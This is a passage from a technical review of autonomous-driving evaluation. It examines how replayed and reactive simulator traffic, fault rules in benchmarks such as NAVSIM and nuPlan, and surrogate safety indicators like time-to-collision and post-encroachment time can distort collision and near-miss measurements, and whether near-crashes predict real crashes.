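| VAD | 165 | 35 | 46 | 35 | 0 |
| All | 656 | 113 | 139 | 195 | 9 |

The figures count episodes with a collision, so the rates are per episode, not per kilometre. Reactive traffic cut the not-at-fault rate by 28 percentage points (95% interval 20 to 38). Of 200 not-at-fault collisions with vehicles under replay, 98% were rear-end. The ego vehicle was standing still in 10% of them, and it had braked harder than 4 m/s² during the previous two seconds in only 6%. Typically, the policy drove a little slower than the recorded car had, and the replayed car behind caught up and hit it. A real driver would have slowed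 down, so most of these crashes probably provide no information about the policy.

The evidence on at-fault collisions is much weaker. According to the abstract, replay under-counts collisions that the ego vehicle causes. At-fault collisions did rise in reactive traffic, from 113 to 139, but this is an increase of 0.04 per episode (interval −0.02 to 0.10), which is not significant by the paper's own account. The rate rose for all four policies, which is suggestive, but they drove the same scenes, so the four results are not independent.

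Even if the increase is real, longer episodes could explain it. According to the paper, an episode ends when the ego vehicle collides with another vehicle. In one of its examples, a replayed car hits the ego vehicle from behind after 5.75 seconds, while in reactive traffic the same drive lasts the full 12 seconds, giving the policy about six more seconds in which to cause a collision itself. Dividing at-fault collisions by time driven would show whether any increase remains.

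The plain collision rate combines the two kinds of collision, and the policies rank differently on it depending on the type of traffic. VAD had the fewest collisions in replay (70 of 165 episodes) but the most in reactive traffic (46). UniAD went from 78 in replay to 29 in reactive traffic, where it had the fewest of the four. These sums may count a few episodes twice, because the paper gives a slightly lower share of replay episodes with a collision, 39–47%. The differences in replay are small enough to be due to chance. Still, someone who chose the policy with the lowest collision rate in replay would have picked the one that crashed most when other cars could brake.

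Composite scores seem to be more stable. Li and colleagues also gave each policy a score that counts only at-fault collisions and includes progress and comfort. This score ranked the policies in the same order in both kinds of traffic, although neighbouring policies were too close to separate. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced the benchmark behind this score, similarly reports that switching the traffic from replay to the IDM had little effect on how well its score agreed with a longer closed-loop test.

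The amount of traffic may matter as much as its behaviour. When Li and colleagues replaced their reactive traffic with just three IDM cars, the collision outcome changed in 52% of UniAD's episodes and 45% of TransFuser's, compared with 5–6% when they reran the same set-up. UniAD's score rose from 0.44 to 0.59. The test changed both the number of cars and their behaviour, so it cannot separate the two effects.

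The simulator may also have caused some of the at-fault collisions. Its rendered images get worse as the ego vehicle strays from the recorded route, and the researchers flagged every moment when they no longer trusted the images. In reactive traffic, only 64% of at-fault collisions happened at moments they still trusted, and only 51% of VAD's did.

Reactive cars cut the number of episodes with a not-at-fault collision from 195 to nine, but the published figures do not show how hard those cars braked, so a follower that eased off looks the same as one that made an emergency stop. Li and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether their reactive traffic matches real driving.

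### Which collisions count against the ego vehicle

Fault rules keep a policy from losing points when a replayed car runs into it, but the rule Cornelisse and colleagues used also excused cut-ins.

AETHER's rule has the same flaw. It counts every collision against the ego vehicle unless the ego vehicle was stationary (below 0.1 m/s) or a faster vehicle hit it from behind. The exemption for rear-end collisions applies even if the ego vehicle has just changed lanes. In the cut-in example, the follower that starts braking after 1.2 seconds hits the ego vehicle from behind at a higher speed, so the ego vehicle is not at fault under this rule.

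NAVSIM uses a more detailed rule. Dauner and colleagues count a collision as the ego vehicle's fault in three cases: it hits something stationary, its front hits anything, or contact occurs on its side while it is in a junction or in more than one lane. nuPlan applies the same three tests. Fault in a cut-in therefore depends on where the cars touch, as the table shows for a moving ego vehicle.

| What happens | AETHER | NAVSIM and nuPlan |
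|---|---|---|
| The ego vehicle has cut in, and the follower hits its rear bumper | Not at fault | Not at fault |
| The ego vehicle is still across the lane line, and the follower hits its side | At fault, unless the contact counts as from behind | At fault |
| The ego vehicle keeps to its lane, and another car drifts into its side | At fault | Not at fault |
| Another car runs a red light and hits the ego vehicle's side in a junction | At fault | At fault |

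NAVSIM and nuPlan excuse only some cut-ins. They penalise a lane change so tight that the cars touch during it, but excuse one that puts the ego vehicle fully into the lane before the follower arrives, as in the worked example. The last row shows the opposite error, where the ego vehicle is blamed because another driver ran a red light.

*NAVSIM* notes that neither benchmark treats rear-end collisions into the ego vehicle as at-fault, so the scene behind the vehicle has little importance. A version of TransFuser with only front-facing cameras scored 83.8 out of 100. The full version, which adds a laser scanner, scored 84.0, and two larger systems with eight cameras pointing in all directions scored 83.4 and 84.0. The researchers suspect that the fault rule partly explains why the scores are so close.

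The angle at which another car counts as "behind" also matters. The Autoware Foundation's *EPDMS metrics*, which documents an open-source implementation of NAVSIM's newer score, sets the threshold at 150 degrees. If the angle is measured from straight ahead to the other car's centre, a car in the next lane, 3 m to the side, counts as behind once it is a little over 5 m back. A car that the ego vehicle was about to cut in on would be in roughly that position.

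A better rule for hits from behind might use the seconds before impact to determine whether the ego vehicle had just entered the other car's lane, and how hard that car would have had to brake to avoid the collision. Blaming the ego vehicle for every such hit would be no improvement, as the 195 episodes in AETHER show.

### What goes into a benchmark score

Benchmarks usually fold collisions into a single score. NAVSIM's version is among the simplest to take apart. The policy receives real sensor data from one moment and plans the next four seconds. A simulator then moves the ego vehicle along that plan while everyone else repeats the recording. The policy cannot revise its plan, so this is an open-loop test, although the score is built from simulated outcomes and not from the distance to the human driver's path. The formula is

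$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

| Term | What it measures | Whom it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| NC, no at-fault collision | 0 after an at-fault collision with a road user, 0.5 after one with a static object, otherwise 1 | The ego vehicle and whoever it hits, but not a follower that hits its rear |
| DAC, drivable area compliance | 0 if any corner of the ego vehicle leaves the drivable area, otherwise 1 | Mostly the ego vehicle |
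| EP, ego progress (weight 5) | Distance along the route, as a share of what a rule-based planner could safely cover | The ego vehicle |
| TTC, time-to-collision (weight 5) | 0 if the ego vehicle comes within 0.9 seconds of a collision on its present course, otherwise 1 | The ego vehicle and road users that are not behind it |
| C, comfort (weight 2) | 1 if the ego vehicle's own acceleration and jerk stay within limits, otherwise 0 | The ego vehicle's passengers |

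Suppose a policy can either wait behind a slow car or cut in 8 m ahead of a faster one. If it waits, it covers 60% of the possible distance and passes everything else, so it scores (3 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.83. If it cuts in, the faster car hits the ego vehicle's rear after about 1.3 seconds, because that car is replayed and cannot brake. Neither the collision term nor the time-to-collision term counts a vehicle behind, so a cut-in that covers the full distance and passes everything else scores (5 + 5 + 2)/12, or 1, despite the crash.

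(The formula applies to each test frame separately, and the published score is the average over frames. Putting TransFuser's average subscores into it gives 80.1, not the 84.0 that *NAVSIM* reports. Failures tend to fall in the same frames, and a frame that already scores zero cannot lose any more.)

The choice of test scenes also removes some close calls. The designers dropped every frame in which the human driver scored below 0.8, to exclude labelling errors. A driver who fails the time-to-collision test can score at most 7/12, or 0.58, so this filter removes every frame with such a failure. Before filtering, human drivers failed that test in about 2% of the training data. Many of those failures were probably labelling errors, but the filter also removed any real ones.

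NAVSIM's second version has more terms. Driving in the correct direction and obeying traffic lights become multipliers alongside the first two, and the weighted average gains lane keeping and a second comfort term:

$$\text{EPDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \text{DDC} \times \text{TLC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{LK} + 2\,\text{HC} + 2\,\text{EC}}{16}$$

The new terms all describe the ego vehicle's own movement, not how other road users had to respond to it, although stopping at red lights and staying out of oncoming lanes do protect other people. If the earlier subscores stayed the same and both maneuvers earned full marks on the new terms, cutting in would still score higher than waiting, 1 to 0.875.

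The second version also counts a term as 1, so the policy isn't penalized, whenever the human driver's trajectory in the same scene violates it too (*Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster*, 2026). This is sensible when a driver has to cross into the oncoming lane to get round an obstacle. But it also lets a policy come dangerously close to another car without penalty wherever the recorded driver came too close to one.

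The second version partly makes up for the fixed plan by scoring the policy again in follow-up scenes. Scenes that start closest to where the first plan ended get the most weight, and the weighted result is multiplied by the first score. A plan that leaves the ego vehicle in an awkward position can therefore lose points in the follow-up scenes.

nuPlan's closed-loop score covers at-fault collisions, the drivable area, driving direction, two measures of progress, time-to-collision, the speed limit and comfort. The documentation gives the same list for replay and for reactive traffic. The original proposal went further. Caesar and colleagues wanted to score lane changes by the time gap to the car ahead and the car behind in the target lane. A gap to the car behind is just what a cut-in shrinks, but it does not appear among the factors that the documentation lists for the 2023 competition.

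Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator, has two main measures. *DriveDPO* (2025) describes the success rate as the share of routes the policy finishes in time without a traffic violation, and the driving score as route completion combined with penalties for violations. Efficiency and comfort are reported separately. Forcing another car to brake affects the main measures only if it counts as a violation or leads to one.

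Newer papers report similar measures. Cho, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding What Shapes the Plan*, tested a driving model that reasons in words about nearby road users before it plans. For open-loop tests, they report a collision rate, an off-road rate and two measures of distance from the recorded path. For 913 closed-loop scenes, they report progress, three safety measures and two distances.

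### Scoring near-collisions in staged conflicts

One recent method does treat near-collisions separately. *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (Rong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem with scripted tests. If an oncoming car follows a fixed timetable and the ego vehicle reaches the junction a few seconds late, the two never meet, so the conflict goes untested. The paper's program tracks the ego vehicle and keeps adjusting the other cars' speeds and routes so that a conflict still happens. If one car can no longer get there in time, another takes over its role.

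The tests covered six policies in six situations, including a car that runs a red light, a car that cuts in, and an overtaking manoeuvre against oncoming traffic. The program first checks that the intended conflict took place, then records up to five failures by the ego vehicle: a collision, a near-collision, harsh swerving, running off the road, and not returning to normal driving afterwards. A policy that avoids a collision by centimetres can therefore do worse than one that stops in good time, even though neither collides.

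There is some evidence that the count varies with driving style. Three of the policies were versions of the IDM. Across the red-light and cut-in tests, the assertive version averaged 3.0 failures, the basic one 2.0 and the conservative one 1.5. These averages are all multiples of a half, so each probably comes from only two runs. Rong and colleagues also give no distance or time below which a pass counts as a near-collision, so another laboratory could not reproduce that part of the score.

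The method mostly tests how the ego vehicle copes with other drivers' bad driving. In the cut-in test, the other car always cuts in on the ego vehicle. The overtaking test comes closest to testing how the ego vehicle's own bad driving affects others, because the ego vehicle may pull out into the path of an oncoming car. But if the oncoming car made an emergency stop with plenty of room left, that would not count as any of the five failures.

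## How are near misses and traffic conflicts measured?

Rong and colleagues count near-collisions without saying how close a pass must be to qualify. Traffic engineers have set such limits since the 1960s, though to assess roads rather than driving policies. Crashes at any one junction are so rare that a highway agency may need years of records to learn whether it is dangerous, but an observer at a busy junction can count dozens of traffic conflicts in an hour.

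### From brake lights to seconds

Perkins and Harris developed the first formal method at General Motors to measure the accident potential of intersections (*Traffic conflict characteristics*, 1967). *Evaluation of the Traffic Conflicts Technique* (Glennon and Thorson, 1975) describes the procedure. Two observers sat in a parked car 100 to 300 feet from an intersection for a ten-hour day. One counted traffic and the other counted conflicts, in 15-minute samples that alternated between two opposite approaches. A conflict was any braking or lane change to avoid a crash, usually identified by a brake light. Traffic violations such as running a red light also counted as conflicts, even with nobody else nearby.

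More than 20 written criteria covered particular manoeuvres. A "weave conflict", for example, occurred when one vehicle cut in by changing lanes into the path of another, and the "offended vehicle" had to brake or swerve. The observer recorded the conflict because of this evasive action, whether or not the cars touched.

A brake light looks the same whether the driver taps the pedal or makes an emergency stop, so later users added grades of severity. Washington State's highway department graded routine conflicts 1, moderate hazards 2 and near misses 3. *Traffic Conflicts as a Diagnostic Tool in Highway Safety*, a Kentucky study by Zegeer and Deen, defined a near miss as a collision "barely avoided by a last-second movement or stop". When two of the study's observers watched the same traffic, their 15-minute conflict counts had a correlation of 0.86 at one intersection and 0.87 at another.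 Some of that agreement probably comes from traffic volume, since both counts tend to rise when the road is busy. The observers may also have counted different events.

Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use a scale of danger*, replaced the observer's judgement with a measurement of the time left until two vehicles would collide. *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions* (Davis, Hourdos and Xiong) explains that in a typical conflict, this time-to-collision falls as the vehicles approach each other, reaches a minimum, and rises again after someone brakes or swerves. Hayward used the minimum to measure how close the two came to a crash.

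In the Swedish conflict technique, which Christer Hydén set out in full in 1987, observers estimate time-to-collision at the moment a road user begins evasive action, so the value reflects how late that person reacted. The technique at first counted any value under 1.5 seconds as a serious conflict. This threshold worked at an urban intersection but not at rural ones, where traffic is faster and needs more time to stop. Swedish researchers therefore began to grade severity by both time-to-collision and speed.

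An international association of conflict researchers agreed on a general definition of a traffic conflict as a situation in which road users come so close that "there is a risk of collision if their movements remain unchanged". Davis and colleagues point out that such definitions refer to something that did not happen. Measuring a conflict therefore requires predicting where the road users would have gone, and the indicators differ mainly in their method of prediction.

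### What the main indicators compute

For one car following another, time-to-collision (TTC) is the gap *d* divided by the closing speed:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{v_{\text{follower}} - v_{\text{leader}}}, \qquad v_{\text{follower}} > v_{\text{leader}}$$

In the earlier cut-in, with a gap of 8 m and a closing speed of 6 m/s, TTC is 1.33 seconds. When paths cross, the usual method assumes both road users continue their current motion and finds the first moment their outlines would overlap. If they would never overlap, TTC is infinite.

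The minimum TTC leaves out how long the danger lasted. Time exposed TTC adds up the time for which TTC was at or below a threshold *τ*:

$$\text{TET} = \int_{t_0}^{t_e} \mathbf{1}\big(\text{TTC}(t) \le \tau\big)\,dt$$

Required deceleration equals the closing speed divided by twice the TTC. The brake threat number is the required deceleration divided by the vehicle's maximum deceleration. A value above 1 means braking alone cannot prevent the crash. If the follower in the cut-in waits half a second before braking, it needs 3.6 m/s², which gives a brake threat number of 0.45 for a car that can brake at 8 m/s². On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.4, the same car can brake at only 3.9 m/s², and the number rises to 0.92.

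These indicators can give conflicting results for a single manoeuvre. Suppose the ego vehicle makes the same cut-in ahead of two different followers, holding its speed each time. One follower brakes at once, at 2.5 m/s², while the other waits half a second and then brakes at 6 m/s².

| | Brakes at once, gently | Waits 0.5 s, brakes hard |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum TTC | 0.80 s | 0.82 s |
| TTC when braking starts | 1.33 s | 0.83 s |
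| Time with TTC at or below 1.5 s | 2.2 s | 1.3 s |
| Highest required deceleration | 2.25 m/s² | 3.6 m/s² |
| Smallest gap | 0.8 m | 2.0 m |

Hayward's minimum is nearly the same for the two followers. The late reaction scores worse on the Swedish value and the required deceleration, while the gentle braking scores worse on the time exposed. Both rankings are reasonable, because the driver who braked gently had an easier time but finished less than a metre from the ego vehicle's bumper. The required deceleration, or the braking itself, is a better measure of how much trouble the cut-in caused the other driver.

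Post-encroachment time (PET) suits crossing paths. It is the time between the first road user leaving a shared patch of road and the second one entering it:

$$\text{PET} = t_{\text{entry}}(\text{second}) - t_{\text{exit}}(\text{first})$$

Suppose the ego vehicle turns across oncoming traffic and its rear bumper clears the oncoming lane after 2.4 seconds. An oncoming car that starts 45 m away at 15 m/s (54 km/h) reaches the same spot after 3 seconds, so the post-encroachment time (PET) is 0.6 seconds, even though neither vehicle had to brake.

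Now suppose the oncoming car starts only 30 m away. At its current speed it would arrive after 2 seconds and hit the ego vehicle. Its driver reacts after half a second, brakes at 6 m/s² and stops 3.75 m short of the spot where they would have collided. The car then pulls away at 2 m/s² and reaches that spot about 4.9 seconds after the start. PET is now 2.5 seconds, even though the driver made an emergency stop.

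*Criticality Metrics* (Westhofen, 2026), a catalogue of more than 40 indicators, warns that a hard stop can end in a high post-encroachment time (PET) because the driver has to speed up again before crossing. PET is also undefined if both road users enter the area where their paths cross before either leaves it. It can be computed only after the encounter is over, so it is useful for scoring a recorded drive but not for warning a driver.

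### How a threshold changes the ranking

An indicator gives a value at every moment, so counting conflicts requires a rule for which values count as one. For required deceleration, Westhofen lists a published scale on which anything under 2 m/s² is at most an ordinary reaction, 2 to 4 is considerable, 4 to 6 is heavy, and 6 or more is emergency braking. On that scale, the cut-in requires a considerable reaction if the follower starts braking within half a second, and emergency braking if it starts after one second.

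The catalogue gives PET thresholds of 1 and 1.5 seconds for a critical encounter and describes anything over 2 seconds as normal. Under these thresholds, the harmless pass in the crossing example counts as critical and the emergency stop as normal.

Published thresholds for TTC vary more. The catalogue lists values from 1 second, which it traces to Hayward, to 3 seconds. *AgentDrive* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026), a set of 300,000 simulated driving scenarios, uses 1 second for a near miss and 0.5 seconds for an unsafe drive. NAVSIM uses 0.9 seconds.

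The choice of threshold can reverse a comparison. For example, two hypothetical policies drive through the same encounters. Policy A has three very close calls, with minimum TTCs of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 seconds. Policy B has seven less severe ones, at 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.4, 2.0, 2.5 and 2.8 seconds. In all other encounters, both policies' minimum TTCs stay above 4 seconds.

| Threshold | Conflicts, policy A | Conflicts, policy B | Policy with fewer |
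|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| 1.0 s | 3 | 0 | B |
| 1.5 s | 3 | 4 | A |
| 3.0 s | 3 | 7 | A |

A researcher who published only one row could make either policy look safer, or make the two look equal, depending on the row. The 3-second row has the most events and so the least statistical noise, but a mild approach counts the same there as a near collision.

Switching indicators has a similar effect. In *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance*, Singh, Weng and colleagues (2023) applied 33 safety metrics, in 51 variants, to the same recordings of one car following another on a straight road. The recordings included normal highway driving, near misses and crashes. They converted each metric's output into a classification and compared the metrics in pairs. Agreement averaged 0.65 on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement).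 Car-following on a straight road is about the simplest kind of conflict, so agreement may well be lower at junctions.

Thresholds can also make scores jump suddenly. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Trajectory Is Safer?*, took one collision from a simulated dataset and shifted the ego vehicle's path sideways in small steps, up to 6 m. A score based on TTC dropped from its maximum to zero between two paths only 2 cm apart. Their own measure, FutureRisk, runs from 0 to 1 and changes smoothly, but its total change over the 6 m was only 0.19, so it barely separated a crash from a pass with plenty of room.

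### Where time-to-collision fails

TTC is finite only when the follower is faster than the leader. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (Laughter, 2026) analysed aerial recordings of 1,041 vehicles on an expressway in Nanjing and found no finite TTC in 51.2% of the 745,540 frames that showed one vehicle following another. Many of these frames are safe, but an infinite TTC does not guarantee safety, although it is usually read that way. A car travelling 10 m behind another at the same 25 m/s (90 km/h) has an infinite TTC and a required deceleration of zero. If the leader brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower takes a second to respond with equal braking, the follower needs 25 m more road than the leader to stop, so the 10 m gap is too short to prevent a collision.

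This example also shows a weakness of TTC, which assumes that nobody changes speed or direction, although many crashes begin when somebody does. The same assumption can produce false alarms, since a driver who is already slowing for a stopped queue may have a low TTC for several seconds without being in danger.

TTC can also be the same in situations that differ greatly in danger. At a TTC of 1.5 seconds, a car closing at 3 m/s in a car park must brake at only 1 m/s² to avoid a collision, while one closing at 20 m/s on a motorway must brake at 6.7 m/s². The Swedish researchers found this problem at rural intersections decades ago, but benchmarks such as AgentDrive still use a single TTC threshold for every speed.

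*Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows this happening over time in a recorded merge. One car slowed to let the other in, and the conflict was nearly over. Two versions of TTC adapted to two-dimensional movement kept falling, to 1.37 and 1.64 seconds, because the cars were still getting closer. Then the predicted paths stopped overlapping and both values jumped to infinity. When TTC indicated the greatest danger, only a further 0.07 m/s² of relative acceleration was needed to avoid contact.

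### Newer measures of risk

Laughter's answer to the blank half of car-following is to imagine that the leader brakes. In this calculation, the leader brakes at a fixed rate from the present moment. The follower keeps its current acceleration (or holds its speed, if it was slowing) through a reaction time, then brakes too. If *g*₀ is the present gap and *s*<sub>min</sub> is the smallest gap in this imagined sequence, the score is

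$$R = 1 - \frac{s_{\min}}{g_0}, \quad \text{limited to the range } 0 \text{ to } 1$$

A score of 1 means the cars would touch. Assuming that both cars brake at 6 m/s² and the reaction time is one second, Laughter found a score above zero in 98.8% of the frames where TTC was blank. The median score in those frames was 0.485, and 7.6% of them led to a hypothetical collision.

The 98.8% is less impressive than it sounds, because a score above zero is normal even for careful driving. When two cars travel at the same steady speed and brake equally hard, the gap shrinks by the distance the follower covers before braking, so the score is the reaction time divided by the time gap between the cars. With a one-second reaction time, a driver who keeps the two-second gap Austria recommends scores 0.5. The share of imagined collisions is more informative, but it depends heavily on the assumed braking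 and reaction time. Across 27 combinations of the two, the share of frames that count as safe under TTC but end in an imagined collision ranged from 0.3% to 66.4%.

Laughter also tested the idea in simulation, with followers that obeyed the Intelligent Driver Model. When the leader braked at 6 m/s² with gaps of 12 to 20 m, the share of followers that hit it rose from 22% to 60% as their acceleration towards it increased. This supports including the follower's acceleration in the measure. An earlier trial with the model's default settings produced no collisions, because the default driver keeps very large gaps. If a policy were tested in such traffic, its mistakes would be less likely than usual to cause collisions.

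Cheng and colleagues address the other weakness, that TTC treats easy and difficult escapes alike. Their evasive acceleration is the smallest constant change in the two road users' relative motion, in any direction, that would keep them apart:

$$\text{EA} = \min_{\mathbf{a}} \|\mathbf{a}\| \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{r}_0(s) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{a}s^2 \notin \mathcal{C} \;\text{ for all } s \in [0, T]$$

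Here **r**₀(*s*) is their predicted relative position after *s* seconds with no evasive action, *C* is the set of relative positions in which they overlap, and *T* is the calculation's time horizon. In the cut-in, braking alone requires 2.25 m/s². If both cars are 1.9 m wide and directly in line, swerving alone requires about 2.1 m/s², and combining the two requires about 1.9 m/s². Davis and colleagues had already proposed ranking conflicts by the smallest evasive action that prevents a crash, and evasive acceleration extends that idea to every direction.

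The researchers compared 658 reconstructed crashes with 44,180 ordinary conflicts from five sets of recordings made in Germany, China and the United States. Evasive acceleration at a random moment in the last 1.5 seconds before a crash was higher than the peak in a random ordinary conflict 93% of the time. For the older measures, the figure ranged from 46% to 87%. The researchers also set each measure's threshold so that a fixed share of ordinary conflicts triggered a false alarm, then checked how long before each crash a lasting warning began.

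| Measure | Median warning, 10% false alarms | Median warning, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Evasive acceleration | 1.8 s | 1.2 s |
| Two-dimensional TTC | 1.5 s | 0.6 s |
| Ordinary TTC | 0.7 s | 0.4 s |
| Required deceleration | 0.5 s | 0.3 s |

Comparing the measures at the same false alarm rate is fairer than comparing them at their customary thresholds. In city traffic, the 10% setting would produce an alert about every four minutes. The crashes came from a separate database, so differences between the recordings may explain some of the separation between crashes and ordinary conflicts, but every measure was tested on the same mixture. The calculation also treats braking and swerving as equally easy. It considers only two road users at a time, so in heavy traffic the easiest escape it identifies might lead into a third car.

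Both of these measures start from physics. Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Collision Risk from Naturalistic Driving with Generalised Surrogate Safety Measures*, instead trained a neural network on everyday driving, without any examples labelled as crashes or as dangerous. The network learns how much space road users normally keep in a given context *X*, which can include their speeds, the direction between them, the weather and the road surface. The risk score then depends on how unusually small the actual spacing *s* is:

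$$M = \log_{10}\left[\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln \Pr(S > s \mid X)}\right]$$

If half of normal encounters in that context have more space, the score is 0. If 99.9% of them do, the fraction in brackets is about 693 and the score is 2.8. In about 693 normal encounters of the same kind, there would then be an even chance of never seeing a smaller spacing.

Jiao and colleagues tested their measure on 2,591 real crashes and near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study of everyday driving. The basic version, which used only the road users' current motion, had an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.9, where 1 would mean catching every dangerous event without a false alarm. Its median warning time was 2.6 seconds. This can't be compared with the 1.8 seconds for evasive acceleration, because the two studies used different events and rules for when a warning counts.

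A measure of this kind has no standard of safety other than what drivers usually do. If most drivers on a road follow too closely, doing so counts as normal there and gets a low score. The human anchor that Cornelisse and colleagues used in training has the same limitation.

Luo and colleagues applied the model from Jiao's team to simulated crashes without retraining it. The model ranked a crash above a non-crash 57% of the time, barely better than guessing, while FutureRisk did so 79% of the time. But FutureRisk had been trained on other examples from the same dataset. On Bench2Drive, which neither model had been trained on, the two scored 82% and 83%.

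FutureRisk also provides a rare example of a risk score and a collision rate ranking real planners differently. Luo and colleagues compared four planners on at most 15 short clips each, and VAD ranked above UniAD on collision rate but below it on risk. This reversal depended almost entirely on one clip, in which UniAD crashed and scored 0.962, while VAD came within 3.4 m of another road user without contact and scored 0.975. Without that clip, their average risk scores were nearly equal. A collision rate misses VAD's close approach, but a score that rates it as slightly worse than an actual crash is hard to accept as an improvement.

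### Who caused the conflict, and who resolved it?

Most of these indicators are symmetric, meaning that their values stay the same if the two road users are swapped. This is a serious drawback for judging a driving policy. Suppose the ego vehicle has been in its lane for a kilometre when a faster car approaches from behind. At a gap of 8 m and a closing speed of 6 m/s, TTC and required deceleration are the same as in the cut-in, even though the ego vehicle did nothing to create this conflict.

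Required deceleration identifies the vehicle that would have to brake, but that is the follower in both cases, so it does not show who was responsible. PET does not show this either. A value of 0.6 seconds could mean that the ego vehicle crossed just in front of a car with priority, or that it gave way properly and crossed just behind. Cheng and colleagues state that evasive acceleration does not depend on which vehicle takes the evasive action, or on how the two share it.

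Luo and colleagues write that some trajectories avoid contact "only because surrounding agents respond favorably". But when they label critical events to train FutureRisk, they use the response of whichever of the two road users braked or swerved harder. An emergency stop by the ego vehicle therefore gets the same label as one by a driver it cut off.

Benchmarks often make a symmetric indicator one-sided by measuring it only for certain pairs of vehicles. Ferrag and colleagues compute TTC only between the ego vehicle and the nearest car ahead. A low TTC therefore counts against the ego vehicle when another driver cuts in front of it, but when the ego vehicle cuts in front of someone else, the car behind is left out of the calculation. NAVSIM's time-to-collision term has the same omission, so adding either measure to a collision rate would do little to reveal a policy that makes others brake.

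In simulation, a researcher could also work out which vehicle created a conflict and which resolved it. To find which created it, the researcher could go back to the last moment before the two vehicles were on a collision course and have one vehicle at a time continue its earlier motion. In the cut-in, the conflict disappears if the ego vehicle stays in its old lane but not if the follower holds its speed, so the ego vehicle created it. To find which resolved it, the researcher could remove each vehicle's reaction in turn. The cars collide if the follower doesn't brake, so the follower resolved the conflict. The answers are less clear when both drivers act at once, for example if the follower speeds up to close the gap just as the ego vehicle moves over.

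Cameras on real roads can at least record who reacted. Khalili, Moshfeghi and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticConflictLens*, built a system of AI agents that searches long traffic videos for conflicts and notes whether each road user braked, stopped, yielded, accelerated or changed direction. They tested it on 96 hours of video from Bellevue, Washington, and New York. It scored 0.84 in Bellevue and 0.80 in New York on a combined measure of missed conflicts and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, while closely inspecting only about a tenth of the footage. Its records include the same kind of information the General Motors observers wrote down about the offended vehicle, but do not assign responsibility for the conflict.

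## Do near misses predict crashes?

Software can now find conflicts in traffic video cheaply, but a low conflict count is evidence of safety only if it goes with a low crash count. The two are related by a simple multiplication:

$$\text{crashes} = \text{conflicts} \times \text{share of conflicts that end in a crash}$$

Conflicts can stand in for crashes when comparing two policies only if about the same share of conflicts end in a crash under each policy. Suppose policy A has 100 conflicts in a million kilometres and 1% of them end in a crash, while policy B has 50 conflicts and 4% of them do. B has half as many conflicts but twice as many crashes. The shares are likely to be similar only if conflicts and crashes have the same causes. Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010) set similar conditions in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*. Near-crashes and crashes must have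 the same or a similar causal mechanism, and their frequencies must be strongly associated in different settings.

### The 100-car study

Guo and colleagues tested these conditions on the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which recorded everyday driving with video and motion sensors. VTTI, the Virginia Tech institute that ran the study, counted 69 crashes, 761 near-crashes and 8,295 milder incidents. In a near-crash, someone had to brake or swerve almost as hard as their vehicle could. A crash was any contact that measurably transferred energy, even a gentle bump at low speed.

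Crashes and near-crashes appeared to have similar causes. Contributing factors, such as drowsiness or an icy road, averaged 2.04 per crash and 2.14 per near-crash, and no factor appeared only in crashes. Drivers' responses differed much more. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, drivers took evasive action in all 377 near-crashes but in only 5 of the 14 crashes. This is partly because the definition of a near-crash requires someone to take evasive action. Guo and colleagues set the difference aside because they did not consider a driver's reaction a risk factor. That is reasonable for studying whether ice or drowsiness is dangerous, but poorly suited to comparing two drivers who react differently, because their reactions partly determine which of them is safer.

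Drivers with more near-crashes also had more crashes. The fitted model predicts about 0.10 crashes for a driver with no near-crashes, 0.28 for one with five and 0.81 for one with ten, an increase by a factor of 1.23 for each additional near-crash. The number of near-crashes was the only predictor, so some of this association may arise because people who drive more have more of both.

The ratio of crashes to near-crashes was less stable, changing significantly with traffic density, road surface and road alignment. Guo and colleagues found no significant change with sex, age group, lighting or weather, but with 69 crashes they could easily have missed a real difference. Every risk factor they checked looked less dangerous when they added near-crashes to the crash data. One would expect this if something like inattention both gets drivers into conflicts and keeps them from avoiding a crash.

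*Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence, 2026) rated the severity of 2,000 near-crashes from SHRP2, the much larger American successor to the 100-car study. It concluded that near-crashes are useful for modelling events of moderate and high severity, but left extreme crashes to future research. A substitute would be most valuable for extreme crashes, because they are the rarest.

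### Hard braking and crash records

*From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google, compared hard braking with ten years of crash records on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,500 in Virginia. The braking data came from cars using Android Auto for navigation. Segments with hard braking outnumbered segments with crashes by 18 to one.

In both states, segments with more hard braking per mile had more crashes, after adjustment for road type, ramps and lanes. The coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia but only 0.02 in California. If that is the natural logarithm, twice as much hard braking goes with 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1.4% more in California. Even the California result is statistically significant, because there are so many segments.

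Li, Shahane and colleagues illustrate their finding with a freeway merge in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the braking rate is over 70 times the average for Californian freeways and police recorded more than 80 crashes in ten years. By the Californian coefficient, 70 times as much braking is associated with only about 9% more crashes, while the presence of a ramp is associated with a crash rate about 3.5 times as high. The researchers suggest that traffic, infrastructure and driving habits may explain why the relationship between braking and crashes differs between California and Virginia. Whatever the reason, a model fitted in Virginia to predict crashes from braking would fail badly in California, even though people were driving in both states.

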